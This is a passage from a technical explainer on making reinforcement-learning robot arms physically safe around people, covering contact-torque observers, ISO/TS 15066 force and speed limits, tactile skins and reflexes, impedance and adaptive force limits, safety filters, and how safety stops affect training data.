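Here q is the list of joint angles, one dot marks a speed and two dots an acceleration. M is the arm's inertia, which depends on its posture, and h combines gravity, friction and the forces from the arm's own movement. τ is the torque the motors supply, and τ_c is the torque that contact produces at the joints.

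Rearranging the equation would give τ_c directly, but only with a measurement of acceleration. Most arms measure joint angles, and calculating acceleration from angles amplifies the noise badly. The momentum observer, which roboticists have used since the 2000s, avoids this step. Momentum is p = M(q)q̇, so it requires only angles and speeds. Its rate of change is

ṗ = Mq̈ + Ṁq̇ = τ − h + Ṁq̇ + τ_c.

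The controller can calculate every term on the right except τ_c, using the torque it has commanded for τ. It adds up the known terms over time to predict the momentum and subtracts the prediction from the measured value. Multiplying the remainder by a constant K gives the estimate r:

r(t) = K [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ − h + Ṁq̇ + r) ds ].

The r inside the integral keeps the estimate from growing for as long as the contact lasts. Taking the rate of change of both sides and inserting the expression for ṗ cancels all the known terms and leaves

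ṙ = K(τ_c − r).

The estimate therefore moves towards the true contact torque, faster when the gap is larger. If someone suddenly leans on the arm with a constant force, the solution is r = τ_c(1 − e^(−Kt)), a delayed and smoothed copy of the contact torque. With K at 50 per second, r reaches 63% of the true value after 20 milliseconds and 95% after 60. If the contact torque is 20 newton-metres, r crosses a threshold of 10 newton-metres after about 14 milliseconds.

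Raising K shortens the delay but lets through more noise. In a joint with an inertia of 2 kilogram-metres squared, a speed error of 0.01 radians per second shifts the estimate by 1 newton-metre when K is 50 and by 4 when K is 200. The threshold has to be higher than this shift, so a larger K does not always let the arm react to a gentler touch.

Errors in the model are harder to deal with because they do not average out. If the gripper picks up a one-kilogram object that is missing from the model and holds it 0.7 metres from the shoulder, the observer estimates a contact torque of about 7 newton-metres for as long as the arm holds the object. An overheated motor has a similar effect. If it delivers only 80% of the 49 newton-metres that the outstretched arm in the earlier example needs, the estimate is wrong by almost 10 newton-metres. Such an error can stop the arm for no reason or hide a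 real push in the opposite direction.

The method also has the leverage problem, but comparing the estimates for different joints helps locate a contact. A push on the forearm usually changes the estimates for the shoulder and elbow but not those for the wrist joints.

### How hard a robot may press on a person

The threshold should depend on what the human body can tolerate. The 2016 edition of ISO/TS 15066 gives maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body. For a hand, the force limit is 280 newtons for brief contact, when the hand can recoil, and 140 newtons for sustained contact, when the robot traps it.

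The specification turns a force limit into a speed limit by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the soft tissue, and its stiffness is k. At the moment of greatest compression both masses move at the same speed, and the spring has absorbed the energy of their relative motion. This energy is ½μv², where μ is the reduced mass given by 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H, with m_R for the robot and m_H for the body part. A spring compressed by a force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives

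v = F / √(μk).

The table applies the formula to a robot with an effective mass of 12 kilograms. The stiffness for the back of the hand, 75 newtons per millimetre, is the value that Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024) take from the 2016 specification in *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*. The chest values are those engineers commonly use with that specification. The last column follows from the same model, in which the force peaks (π/2)√(μ/k) after contact begins.

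| Contact | m_H | k | μ | Force limit | Highest speed | Time to peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to recoil | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 0.57 kg | 280 N | 1.35 m/s | 4 ms |
| Chest, free to recoil | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 9.2 kg | 280 N | 0.58 m/s | 30 ms |
| Hand, trapped against a bench | Cannot move | 75 N/mm | 12 kg | 140 N | 0.15 m/s | 20 ms |

The chest is softer than the hand but requires a much lower speed, because a hand is light and the robot knocks it aside. A hand against the bench cannot move aside, so the permitted speed falls by a factor of nine. Even the 250 millimetres per second that applies in manual mode would produce about 237 newtons in this model. The motors may also keep pushing after the impact, so the controller has to limit their force separately.

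These limits date from 2016, so a developer should confirm each value in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 before setting a speed. Some researchers also dispute the 2016 approach. Rustler and colleagues cite tests that suggest the limits are too strict in practice. They also cite a critique of how the specification estimates the robot's mass.

The times in the last column limit what a contact sensor can do. The force on a free hand peaks after 4 milliseconds. By then, the momentum observer with K at 50 has reached at most a fifth of the true value, and the brakes have not begun to close. A stop based on that observer cannot reduce the first peak, so the arm has to be slow enough before it touches anyone. The stop still matters for continued pushing, trapping or a second blow.

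Padding helps because it works without the robot having to react. A pad with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, placed over a hand with a stiffness of 75, gives a combined stiffness of 18.75, a quarter of the hand's alone. That doubles the permitted speed to 2.7 metres per second, but only if the pad can compress by 11 millimetres before it is squashed flat.

Force alone is also a poor guide when the contact area is small. Rustler and colleagues report that pain on the human arm begins at pressures of 100 to 300 newtons per square centimetre. A metal pin on the plug with a 0.1 square centimetre tip reaches the lower figure at 10 newtons. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore restrict their force criterion to blunt impact and sustained contact, and say that clamping, sharp edges and tools need additional criteria. They point out that tolerance limits usually come from controlled impacts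 or slow compression tests, and that a robot near a premature baby's head would need evidence specific to that use. Putting a blunt cover over the plug's pins during training may do more good than lowering the force limit.

### The AIRSKIN experiment

A sensitive threshold protects people but also stops the robot for touches that could not hurt anyone. Rustler and colleagues measured this trade-off on a Universal Robots UR10e, a six-jointed arm that they covered with eleven AIRSKIN pads. The arm made the movements of a pick-and-place job with its end moving at 0.5 metres per second, and each run could include at most one collision. The arm hit a virtual ball in 720 simulated runs and a force-measuring device held in a person's hand in 216 real runs.

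The arm had two possible reactions. It either stopped until the contact ended or moved the affected part away from the contact. Rustler and colleagues defined three pressure thresholds and compared four ways of assigning them to the pads:

| Setting | How it assigns the thresholds | Real collisions with a reaction | Average real run, stopping | Average real run, moving away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
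| Uniform | Most sensitive threshold on every pad | 100% | 9.96 s | 9.98 s |
| Body parts | Medium on the slower upper arm, most sensitive elsewhere | 86% | 9.20 s | 9.22 s |
| Link velocity | By the force each pad could exert at its current speed | 63% | 8.04 s | 8.06 s |
| Effective mass | The same, with a better estimate of the mass behind the pad | 35% | 7.28 s | 5.97 s |

The link-velocity setting predicts a force for each pad 25 times per second by rearranging the speed formula. A pad gets the most sensitive threshold if the predicted force is 280 newtons or more, the medium one between 140 and 280, and the least sensitive one below 140. This setting assumes that half of the moving mass up to the pad takes part in the impact, as in the 2016 specification. The effective-mass setting instead calculates the mass from the arm's posture and direction of movement, because the same arm can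 be much harder to push back in one direction than in another.

Going from the uniform to the effective-mass setting shortened the average run by 27% when the arm reacted to collisions by stopping and by 40% when it reacted by moving away. Almost all of this gain in the real runs comes from avoiding an assumed restart. Rustler and colleagues added five seconds to every run in which the arm reacted, to represent the time someone would need to restart it. With the effective-mass setting, the arm reacted in 65 percentage points fewer collisions, which alone saves 3.2 seconds per run, out of a measured saving of 3.3 seconds averaged over the two reactions. An arm that resumed by itself as soon as the contact ended would save only about a tenth of a second. If a technician needed a minute for each restart, the saving would be far larger than the one reported.

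The measured forces suggest that many of the contacts were safe without a reaction from the arm. On the hand and lower arm, the measuring device recorded averages of only 74 to 125 newtons, while the specification's formula predicted 276 to 293. The soft pads, which the formula leaves out, probably explain part of the difference.

The evidence is weaker for the upper arm. With the link-velocity and effective-mass settings, the robot reacted to only 28% of the real collisions there. Rustler and colleagues attribute the low rate mainly to differences in sensitivity between the pads, because they had chosen the pressure thresholds from impacts on the hand and lower arm. There was too little room to measure impacts on the upper arm, so nobody knows how hard it hit. If a pad is less sensitive than its setting implies, the protection is faulty even if the setting is sensible.

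AIRSKIN normally connects directly to the robot's safety controller and signals only contact or no contact. To get graded pressure readings, Rustler and colleagues connected it to a research computer instead, and made the robot's own collision detection less restrictive so that the skin would react first. Their adaptive thresholds therefore ran in ordinary software without a performance level. A safer arrangement for a robot in training would keep a fixed limit in the safety controller and let the software react earlier and more gently.

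### False stops and the force a task needs

A false stop can happen because the sensor reports a contact that never occurred, or because it correctly reports a harmless one.

Sensor noise can produce the first kind often because the controller checks the threshold so many times. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the controller takes 1,000 independent readings per second, noise crosses a threshold at four times its standard deviation about every 32 seconds. At six times the standard deviation, the interval grows to nearly 12 days. Real readings depend partly on the ones before, so the intervals are usually longer, but they still increase steeply with the threshold. The controller can also wait for several high readings in a row, but the robot then stops later.

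Harmless contact is the greater problem for plug insertion because it can trigger the safety stop. Suppose the plug needs 40 newtons to go in. A 5-newton stop like the one in the Soma-cube cell would end every attempt before the plug was in. Raising the limit to 50 newtons for the whole arm would let the robot finish, but would also let the elbow push into someone with ten times as much force.

The solution is to set different limits for different parts of the robot, directions of force and stages of the task. The skin on the forearm and elbow can keep its sensitive threshold throughout, since those parts do not need to touch anything. The limit at the wrist sensor can be 50 newtons along the axis of the plug and perhaps 10 sideways, where a large force means the plug has jammed. A controller can also adjust its force limits as the task proceeds.

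A finger between the plug and the socket is still hard to detect from force alone, because the wrist sensor registers the same force whether the plug meets plastic or skin. But if the plug meets resistance 15 millimetres before it should reach the socket, something is in the way. The controller can therefore keep the force limit at a few newtons until the pins have entered the socket, and raise it only for the last stretch. This requires an accurate record of where the socket is, and the record will be wrong if the learner knocks the socket out of place.

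Pagliarani and colleagues mention another approach, in which a learned program uses tactile patterns to distinguish intended contact from accidental collisions. This could prevent many needless interruptions. But the program, like the policy, can fail in unfamiliar situations, so it should not be able to lift the outer limit.

### Reflexes that bypass the main computer

In many robots, a touch signal goes to a central computer, where a program processes it and sends a command to the motors. A policy that runs 50 times per second can delay this response by up to 20 milliseconds. A reflex is a shorter, dedicated route from sensor to motor.

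Researchers often call the triggering signal "pain". Sami Haddadin, a roboticist who has worked on such signals for years, says in TUM's *Why robots need reflexes* that artificial pain is "nothing more than a technical signal". Babayeva and colleagues use the term "artificial nociception", meaning the detection of potentially damaging stimulation, and distinguish it from subjective pain.

An analogue circuit is one way to build such a route. *Bio-inspired Reflex System for Learning Visual Information for Resilient Robotic Manipulation*, a project at EPFL in Lausanne, Switzerland, tested one on a robot that handled cubes on a mock stove. The circuit bypassed the robot's central processing, so the robot released "hot" objects at least twice as fast. The project's summary gives the gain only as a ratio, which makes the result hard to apply to collisions. For example, halving a delay of 400 milliseconds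 would still leave the robot far too slow to soften an impact.

*Near-sensor Computing for Rapid Visuotactile Perception* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports reaction times for a sensor that films the inside of a soft surface and calculates from the images how deeply an object presses into it. A chip at the sensor does the calculation and triggers a motor when the depth passes a threshold. The motor began to move 28.3 milliseconds after contact on average, compared with 169.9 milliseconds when a different sensor sent its images to a PC. The motor accounts for 18.1 of the 28.3 milliseconds, so a faster chip would reduce the delay only a little.

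Most of the sixfold difference in delay must come from something other than the PC's calculation speed, such as the camera, the USB connection and the scheduling of programs on the PC. On a desktop processor, the same depth calculation took less than 1 millisecond in 99% of frames. The two sensors also differed, and the one with the chip can take up to 400 images per second. A developer who wants a faster reflex should therefore look first at the sensor and its connection.

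Wang and colleagues tested how much such delays matter in an impact. Their G1 humanoid swung an arm down onto a box, and a reflex pulled the arm back, with the command reaching the motors within 10 milliseconds of contact. Adding a delay of 20 milliseconds, roughly one cycle of the policy, raised the first force peak from 14.25 to 21.64 newtons and the impulse (the force added up over the duration of the contact) from 0.12 to 0.26 newton-seconds. The rest of the reflex stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of the delay well. However, the forces were far below the limits for people, and a stiffer contact would peak sooner and leave less time to react.

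A fast reflex can also conflict with the policy. Training often teaches a humanoid's policy to resist pushes and return to its planned movement, and a sudden withdrawal resembles a push. Wang and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the reflex from the joint positions that the policy receives and adding it back to the motor commands. They also trained the policy to act as it would without the reflex. Without these measures, the policy worked against the reflex, and the average withdrawal shrank from 11.1 to 6.7 centimetres. Even with them, the robot touched the same obstacle again in 59% of trials. The reflex bypasses the policy but still runs as software on the robot's computer, so it does not replace a wired stop.

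City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) announces a skin that triggers protective movements under intense or persistent pressure without central processing. "Neuromorphic" means the electronics imitate nerves. According to BGR's *Can Robots Feel Pain?*, each sensor sends electrical pulses that become more frequent as pressure rises. A circuit that the developers call a "pain center" fires if the pressure passes a threshold or stays moderately high for long enough. Having both conditions makes sense because the limits for people also allow less force when contact lasts longer.

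The skin has a separate signal for damage to itself. Each area sends an "all clear" pulse every 75 to 150 seconds, even without any touch, and a missing pulse indicates that something has cut or broken that area, as The Debrief's *Robots with Feelings* explains. Someone can then replace the magnetic patch. The wire loop in an emergency stop uses the same fail-safe principle but responds much faster. The pulse suits maintenance better than protection, because a torn patch could go unnoticed for more than two minutes, enough for six or seven episodes of plug insertion.

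It is unclear how fast the Hong Kong reflex works. The time between touch and movement is missing from both the university's announcement and the abstract of *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin* (2025), a doctoral thesis at the university that presents the same skin. The abstract gives a response time of 127 milliseconds, but for a different sensor. The Debrief adds that several simultaneous touches can confuse the system, which would be a serious weakness in a fall or when a person grabs the arm with both hands. BGR describes the skin as a research project that no company has yet built into a product.

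A reflex also needs a suitable movement. Haddadin gives the example of a robot that touches a hot stove and stops while still touching it. Ackerman's *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain* describes a controller with three classes of reaction, which Haddadin and Johannes Kuehn presented in 2016. After a light contact, the arm retracts smoothly and returns when the contact ends. After a moderate one, it retracts faster and further. In the severe class, where the robot may be damaged, the motors only counteract gravity and damp the motion, so the arm stays up but yields when someone pushes it. This could help a person whose hand is trapped, if the sensors and motors still work.

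Babayeva and colleagues compared three kinds of withdrawal on their skin-covered arm with 15 participants. The first moved four joints by the same amount wherever the person touched the arm, the second imitated human reflexes, and the third moved the touched pad straight back. Participants judged the straight retreat the most appropriate reaction to touch, but they most often chose the fixed movement as the one that felt safest. The sample is small, and how safe people feel is not a measure of physical safety. Still, the fixed movement has a practical advantage during training, because people near the arm can learn where it will go and stay clear.

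## Force and motion limits beneath the learned policy

Unlike a stop, which ends a bad movement, software between the policy and the motors can prevent the movement or make it gentler without ending the episode. In a typical arrangement, the policy sends a target about ten times per second. A safety filter may change or block the target, a compliant controller turns it into forces, and fixed limits cap the resulting position, speed and torque.

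### Fixed limits on position, speed and torque

The simplest limits are numbers that stay fixed during training. A workspace limit is usually a virtual box that the tool must not leave, a speed limit caps the energy of a collision, and a torque limit caps how hard each motor can turn.

A robot arm's elbow can hit the bench even when its tool stays within its permitted region. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) applied 21 constraints to a seven-jointed arm that plays air hockey. Fourteen keep the joints within their range, five keep the tool at the right height and inside the table's edges, and two keep the elbow and shoulder off the table.

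Torque limits control the force at the tool only crudely, because gravity uses up part of the torque. The outstretched arm in the earlier example needs 49 newton-metres at the shoulder to stay up. If the limit is 60, a tool 0.8 metres from the shoulder can push upwards with 14 newtons but press down with 136, because gravity then adds to the motor's effort. A limit below 49 would let the arm sag. Many controllers therefore calculate the torque needed to counter gravity and limit only the remainder, so the limit depends on a correct model of the arm and its load.

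### Impedance control

An impedance controller makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected the tool to its target. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, a software package for training real robots, give the law as

F = k_p e + k_d ė + F_ff + F_cor.

F is the force the controller asks for, and e is the distance from the tool to the target. The stiffness k_p sets how strongly the tool is drawn to the target, and the damping k_d resists fast changes in e. F_ff is any force added in advance, and F_cor corrects for forces that the arm's rotation produces. When the tool presses steadily against something, ė is zero and the contact force is roughly k_p e.

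For the earlier target ten centimetres behind the socket plate, lowering the stiffness from 5,000 to 500 newtons per metre cuts the force from 500 newtons to 50, but it also makes the arm less precise. A cable tugging on the gripper with 10 newtons would shift the tool by two centimetres instead of two millimetres, and the plug would miss the socket.

Luo and colleagues keep the stiffness and limit the distance instead. Their controller runs 1,000 times per second, each time keeping the target within a distance Δ of the tool's actual position. If Δ is 8 millimetres, the spring can press with at most 40 newtons, however far behind the plate the policy aims. The arm can still move quickly in free space, because the controller updates the target 100 times for every command from the policy, and 100 steps of 8 millimetres add up to 80 centimetres.

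Applying this limit in the fast controller, rather than to the policy's actions, avoids slowing the robot's movement and learning. If each of the policy's actions could move the tool only 8 millimetres, ten times per second, the tool could travel no faster than 8 centimetres per second. For fragile circuit boards, Luo and colleagues say, Δ may have to be a few micrometres, and a policy limited to such steps would take far too long to learn. With the limit in the fast controller, a Franka Panda arm learned in about 20 minutes, starting from 20 demonstrations, to insert a component into a circuit board, and then succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials.

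The limit controls force better during steady pressing than on impact. The guaranteed maximum in *SERL* is k_pΔ + 2k_dΔf, where f is the controller's frequency. With a damping of 100 newton-seconds per metre, the second term alone is 1,600 newtons. That term assumes that the distance to the target flips from one extreme to the other within a millisecond, so real forces should be much lower, but the formula gives no useful guarantee. The formula also leaves out the arm's momentum, which can produce a large force before the spring has any effect, so the arm still needs a speed limit.

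A program can also vary the stiffness during the task. *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence* (Zhang, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Genoa, presents an add-on for vision-language-action models in which a vision-language model guides the arm's compliance. This could help when a robot moves from a steel part to a cable, but even a low stiffness can produce a large force if the target is far enough from the arm, so such a system also needs a fixed limit on the distance or the force.

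### A force limit that shrinks on contact

A single force limit has to suit both fast movement through the air and delicate contact. Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *SHaRe-RL*, use one that changes with the measured force:

F_lim = α(|F_meas|) F_max, with α(F) = α_min + (1 − α_min)e^(−F/θ).

F_max is the largest force the controller may command, and α is a fraction that equals 1 when the wrist sensor measures no force. As the measured force grows, α falls towards its minimum, α_min, at a rate set by θ. The program applies the limit separately along each axis. On the UR3e used, a small six-jointed arm, the limit is 30 newtons in free motion and settles at 5 newtons in contact.

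The proof that the force settles assumes rigid contact, meaning that the force measured at each step equals the force commanded at the previous step. Each limit then determines the next force, which determines the next limit. If the force starts near the settling force F*, it converges to F* when |α′(F*)| F_max is less than 1, meaning that the limit does not react too sharply to a small change in force.

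Whether this condition holds depends on α_min. With illustrative values of 0.12 for α_min and 1.70 newtons for θ, the settling force is 5 newtons. An arm commanded to push with 20 newtons then produces forces of 20, 3.6, 6.8, 4.1 and 6.0 newtons in successive steps, and the swings keep shrinking. If α_min is zero and θ is chosen to give the same settling force, the condition fails and the force alternates between 20 newtons and almost zero.

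In both sequences the first force is the full 20 newtons, because the limit cannot shrink until the sensor has measured something. Stranghöner and colleagues tested this by commanding 20 newtons against a rigid stop. Over 20 trials, the force took an average of 0.303 seconds to come within 1 newton of the 5-newton target, then stayed there with a standard deviation of 0.37 newtons. This controls sustained pressure well but is much too slow to soften a blow to a hand, where the force peaks after a few milliseconds.

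The rigid-contact assumption also excludes some situations that matter for people's safety, such as someone walking into the gripper. The measured force then comes from the person's movement rather than the command, so lowering the limit does not remove it. The limits also apply to each axis separately, so forces of 5 newtons along each of three axes can combine to 8.7 newtons.

After three hours of training, the SHaRe-RL policy inserted industrial connectors with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres in all 20 test attempts. It took 3.5 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 for a human expert steering the arm. HIL-SERL, a successor to *SERL* in which people correct the robot during training, succeeded 65% of the time and averaged 7.4 seconds. However, this gap mostly reflects other differences. In SHaRe-RL, scripted movements handle the approach and the policy controls only three directions,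 whereas the HIL-SERL policy had to solve the whole insertion in six. Each method was also trained only twice.

Stranghöner and colleagues also compared the force limits while people steered the arm to record demonstrations. All attempts with the adaptive limit succeeded, taking 4.5 seconds on average. With a fixed limit on the distance to the target, 90% succeeded, taking 5.2 seconds, and the rest ran out of time. The adaptive limit therefore seems to save some time, while the large improvement in learning comes mainly from giving the policy a smaller problem.

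### Filters that correct a command

Force limits restrict how hard the arm can push. A safety filter acts earlier, while the arm is moving, and can keep it away from anything it should not touch at all.

Many filters use a control barrier function. This is a quantity h, calculated from the positions of the robot and its surroundings, that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

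ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α here is a function that rises with h and is zero when h is zero. The closer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge it may not go further. If the policy's command breaks the rule, the filter searches for the nearest command that obeys it, by minimising |u − u_ref|² over the permitted commands u, where u_ref is what the policy asked for.

If h is the distance between the plug and a technician's hand, and α(h) is 5h, the arm may approach a stationary hand at up to 1 metre per second from 20 centimetres away, and at up to 0.1 metres per second from 2 centimetres away. The filter leaves slower or sideways movements unchanged. If the hand is moving towards the plug at 1.6 metres per second and is 20 centimetres away, the arm must retreat at at least 0.6 metres per second. A filter that treats the hand as stationary would let the arm continue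 forwards at 1 metre per second.

The motors must also be able to brake as hard as the rule requires. An arm that slows down exactly along this limit has to brake at 5 metres per second squared when its speed is 1 metre per second, but the arm in the stopping-distance example can brake at only 3.33. The factor of 5 would have to fall to about 3.3, which would make the arm slower everywhere near the hand. Liu and colleagues describe designing constraints that respect the motors' limits as an open problem.

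When the plug touches the socket, it may stick, slide or bounce, and the equations of motion change abruptly each time. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single barrier function often stops being valid at these transitions. This kind of filter is therefore better suited to keeping the arm away from the technician than to supervising the insertion.

### Filters that offer only safe actions

Liu and colleagues' method, ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold), gives the learner a different set of actions, all of which translate into safe movements.

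The method adds a variable μ for the remaining margin, such as the distance to the bench. The requirement that the distance d be at least zero then becomes the equation d − μ = 0, with μ never negative. The combinations of d and μ that satisfy the equation form a surface called the constraint manifold, and movement along this surface keeps the equation true. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) compares this to a point that stays on a sphere by always moving tangentially to it. The program also makes μ change more slowly as it approaches zero, so μ never reaches zero.

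In the simplest case, with one direction of movement, the learner's chosen speed u becomes

ḋ = u βd / √(1 + β²d²),

where β sets how close to the boundary the slowing begins. With β at 10 per metre, the arm moves at 99.5% of the chosen speed one metre from the bench, 71% at ten centimetres and 10% at one centimetre. The learner can explore with any random u without driving the tool into the bench. For a complete robot the command is

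[u_s, u_μ] = −J⁺ψ − λJ⁺c + Bu.

Here u_s is the command to the robot, and u_μ is the matching change in the margins. B contains the directions along the surface. The term with ψ cancels any drift towards danger that the command did not cause, such as drift caused by an approaching obstacle. The term with c pulls the robot back with strength λ if it has left the surface. J⁺ converts both corrections into commands.

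ATACOM does not have to search for the best command at every step, as the usual barrier-function filter does. In a simulated drone task, it was also safer and less sensitive to disturbances than a barrier-function filter, though ATACOM's developers ran the comparison. With one cautious setting, a simulated robot slowed so much that it failed to reach its target in the time allowed.

Both kinds of filter need a model of how the robot responds to commands, a formula for every forbidden region, and the position and velocity of anything that moves. For complicated shapes, *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) replaces the formula with a learned estimate of distance, which can have errors.

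Liu and colleagues measured how poor velocity information affects a simulated robot that has to reach a target among ten obstacles moving in circles. The table shows the share of 1,000 episodes in which the robot arrived in time without a collision.

| Top speed of the obstacles | Exact velocities | Velocities estimated from noisy positions | Obstacles treated as stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the robot's | 100% | 93% | 55% |
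| Equal to the robot's | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| One and a half times the robot's | 87% | 58% | 24% |

Even exact velocities were not enough against fast obstacles, because sometimes no safe movement was left. The developers acknowledge in the Robohub article that the method works step by step without looking ahead, so several obstacles together can trap the robot.

A wrong model of the robot had a similar effect. In simulated air hockey, 0.1% of training episodes broke a constraint when the model was correct, mainly because the program updated its commands only 50 times per second and the arm did not follow them exactly. When the model overstated the arm's top speed by 10% or more, violations increased because the filter relied on speeds the arm could not reach. Understating the top speed generally gave fewer violations but weaker shots, so a developer who is unsure of the top speed should choose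 a low estimate.

Within these limits, the method made real-world training practical. A policy that scored in 87% of attempts in simulation scored in only 12% on a real KUKA arm. After 3,000 more episodes on the real table, over about 24 hours, it scored in 71%, and the largest constraint violation in the evaluations was close to zero. Such a filter works best in surroundings like these, where the table was bolted down and its edges were known.

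### ContactRL and handovers from a human palm

Taking a screw from someone's palm requires touching the person, so a filter that keeps the robot away from them would not work. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward for gentle contact with a limit on energy.

The policy was trained in simulation, with a penalty whenever the force on the hand exceeded 50 newtons. A version rewarded only for reaching the object exceeded that force in 52% of runs. Adding the force penalty cut this to 13%, and adding further terms for smooth movement and a slower approach cut it to 0.2%. The final policy completed about 87% of its simulated attempts.

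On the real UR3e, a filter between the policy and the robot's driver keeps the kinetic energy of the gripper, ½mv², below 0.30 joules. Mulkana and colleagues use a mass of 0.93 kilograms, which gives a speed limit of 0.80 metres per second. The filter scales down faster commands without changing their direction and only smooths slower ones.

Twelve people took part in 360 handovers with five kinds of object. The force perpendicular to the palm stayed below 10 newtons in every trial and below 7 in 95% of them. This is good evidence that the complete system is gentle in ordinary use, but it doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because all the real handovers used it.

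Mulkana and colleagues also claim too much when they say the energy limit guarantees a force below 50 newtons. In the spring model from the contact specification, a mass of 0.93 kilograms that hits a free hand at 0.80 metres per second produces about 133 newtons. The force would stay below 50 newtons only if the contact were about seven times softer than the specification assumes for the back of the hand. The mass figure is also doubtful, because part of the arm moves with the gripper. The forces in the trials were probably low because the policy had learned to approach slowly, and further training could change that.

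The participants also helped, since they had instructions to act cautiously and some moved their hands slightly to complete the pickup. In a separate test of 30 reaching movements, half ended more than a centimetre from the goal. An error of a centimetre could bring the gripper down on a fingertip, though it matters little on an open palm.

### VLA-Stem and the collisions that remain

Vision-language-action models are expensive to retrain, so some developers handle obstacle avoidance in a separate layer. *VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small policy to carry out its plans.

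The large model produces a short series of movements, and the small policy treats them as a path to follow. The small policy also receives the arm's joint positions and a box around each obstacle, and it may go around an obstacle or wait for it to pass. It learned this in simulation, first without obstacles, then with fixed ones and finally with moving ones. Its reward counts progress along the path without requiring the original timing, so it isn't penalized for waiting.

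Zou and colleagues then used it on a real UR7e arm for two tasks, putting objects into a container and stacking. An extra camera located the obstacles using printed markers attached to them. In trials with obstacles, collision rates fell from 73–100% to 20–40%, and success rates rose from 0–20% to 47–60%. Each rate comes from only 15 trials, so the lowest collision rate represents three collisions and is compatible with a true rate from about 4 to 48%.

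The improvement is large, but an arm that made 1,000 such attempts a day would still collide 200 to 400 times. The training program only penalizes collisions and weighs that penalty against finishing the task, so the policy can learn to accept some risk. The layer lets the arm do more work between collisions, but the force limits beneath it must make each collision harmless, including those with obstacles that have no printed marker, such as a hand.

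In simulation, Zou and colleagues compared their layer with a barrier-function filter, which applies a mathematical rule and received the exact positions of the obstacles. Even the version that also protected parts of the arm above the gripper had collisions or other violations in 16 to 38% of episodes. Some of the filter's better results came from episodes in which the arm fumbled the grasp and never reached the obstacle. A collision rate therefore means little without the success rate, because an arm can avoid collisions by failing at its task.

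### Whether software limits can replace hardware protection

If software can hold the force at 5 newtons and steer around obstacles, a separate stopping circuit may not be worth its cost. The case for leaving it out is strongest for a light, weak arm. Suppose half a kilogram of the arm takes part in a collision, and its motors can move it no faster than 0.5 metres per second and push with at most 10 newtons at the gripper. In the spring model, it hits a free hand with about 72 newtons and a trapped one with about 97, both below the 2016 limits, even if every program fails at once.

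The argument is sound for blunt contact at the gripper, but the protection comes from the arm's small motors, and the software adds little. The joint can still be dangerous. If the arm's reach is 0.4 metres, 10 newtons at the gripper correspond to 4 newton-metres at the joint, enough to squeeze a finger two centimetres from the axis with 200 newtons. Covering the joint or making the gap too wide to trap a finger solves this.

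A stronger arm depends on the software being right, and the software can be wrong in several ways, such as using an inaccurate model of the arm. If the filter assumes that the arm brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it will start braking an arm moving at 1 metre per second when the hand is ten centimetres away. If a heavy load reduces the braking to 3.33 metres per second squared, the arm will still be moving at 0.58 metres per second when it reaches the hand.

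The filter cannot account for an obstacle that the program has missed. The barrier function, h, is calculated from the objects on the program's list, so a hand hidden behind the gripper, or one the camera has not recognised, does not change h. The filter will therefore pass a command that drives the plug into the hand. A contact sensor connected to the safety controller can still react, because it does not need to identify what it has touched.

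If the computer running a software filter crashes, the result depends on the last command the motors received. If that command was a position target that the controller had already limited to 8 millimetres, the arm holds its position and presses with up to 40 newtons. If it was a speed command of 0.5 metres per second, the arm keeps moving at that speed until something else stops it. A watchdog with a limit of 20 milliseconds would begin the stop after one centimetre, provided it runs on separate hardware. Commercial arms such as the UR3e have a safety controller from the manufacturer beneath any research software, so success with a software filter on such an arm is not evidence that the filter could work alone.

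The software limits are still useful because they act before contact and prevent many interruptions. The limit in the safety controller should be set for the case where they all fail. If a hand could end up between the plug and the bench, the 12-kilogram arm in the earlier table should move no faster than 0.15 metres per second in that area. At that speed, crossing 30 centimetres takes two seconds of a twenty-second episode. The arm can move faster wherever a screen keeps hands out.

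## How stops, contacts and interventions change what the robot learns

Every stop, force limit and takeover changes the data the policy learns from. If the arm with the plug stops halfway through an attempt, the training program has to handle the unfinished record, and handling it badly can make the next attempt rougher.

### One stopped attempt, recorded in four ways

Suppose the reward is 0.1 for each step that brings the plug closer to the socket and 1 for seating it, with no discounting. In step 1 the arm moves over the socket, and in step 2 it lowers the plug until the pins touch the rim of the holes. In step 3 it pushes sideways with 14 newtons, and the safety controller stops it because the limit on sideways force is 10 newtons.

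The training program can discard the attempt, end it with no further reward, penalise it, or learn from an operator's correction. To make the correction, the operator moves the arm back to its position after step 2, lifts and realigns the plug, and pushes it in.

| Treatment | What the record contains | Reward after step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | Nothing | None | None |
| End with no further reward | Steps 1 to 3 | 0 | 0.2 |
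| Penalise | Steps 1 to 3, with a penalty of 1 for the stop | −1 | −0.8 |
| Learn from a correction | Steps 1 and 2, then the operator's movements | 1 | 1.2 |

Discarding stopped attempts biases the training data because it removes failures and keeps successes. Suppose forcing the plug in works half the time and triggers a stop the other half, while careful alignment works 80% of the time and never triggers a stop. The reward for seating the plug then averages 0.5 per attempt for forcing and 0.8 for alignment. If the program discards the stopped attempts, every remaining forced attempt is a success, so forcing appears to average 1 and the policy shifts towards it. Discarding makes more sense in imitation learning, where the program copies whatever the record contains.

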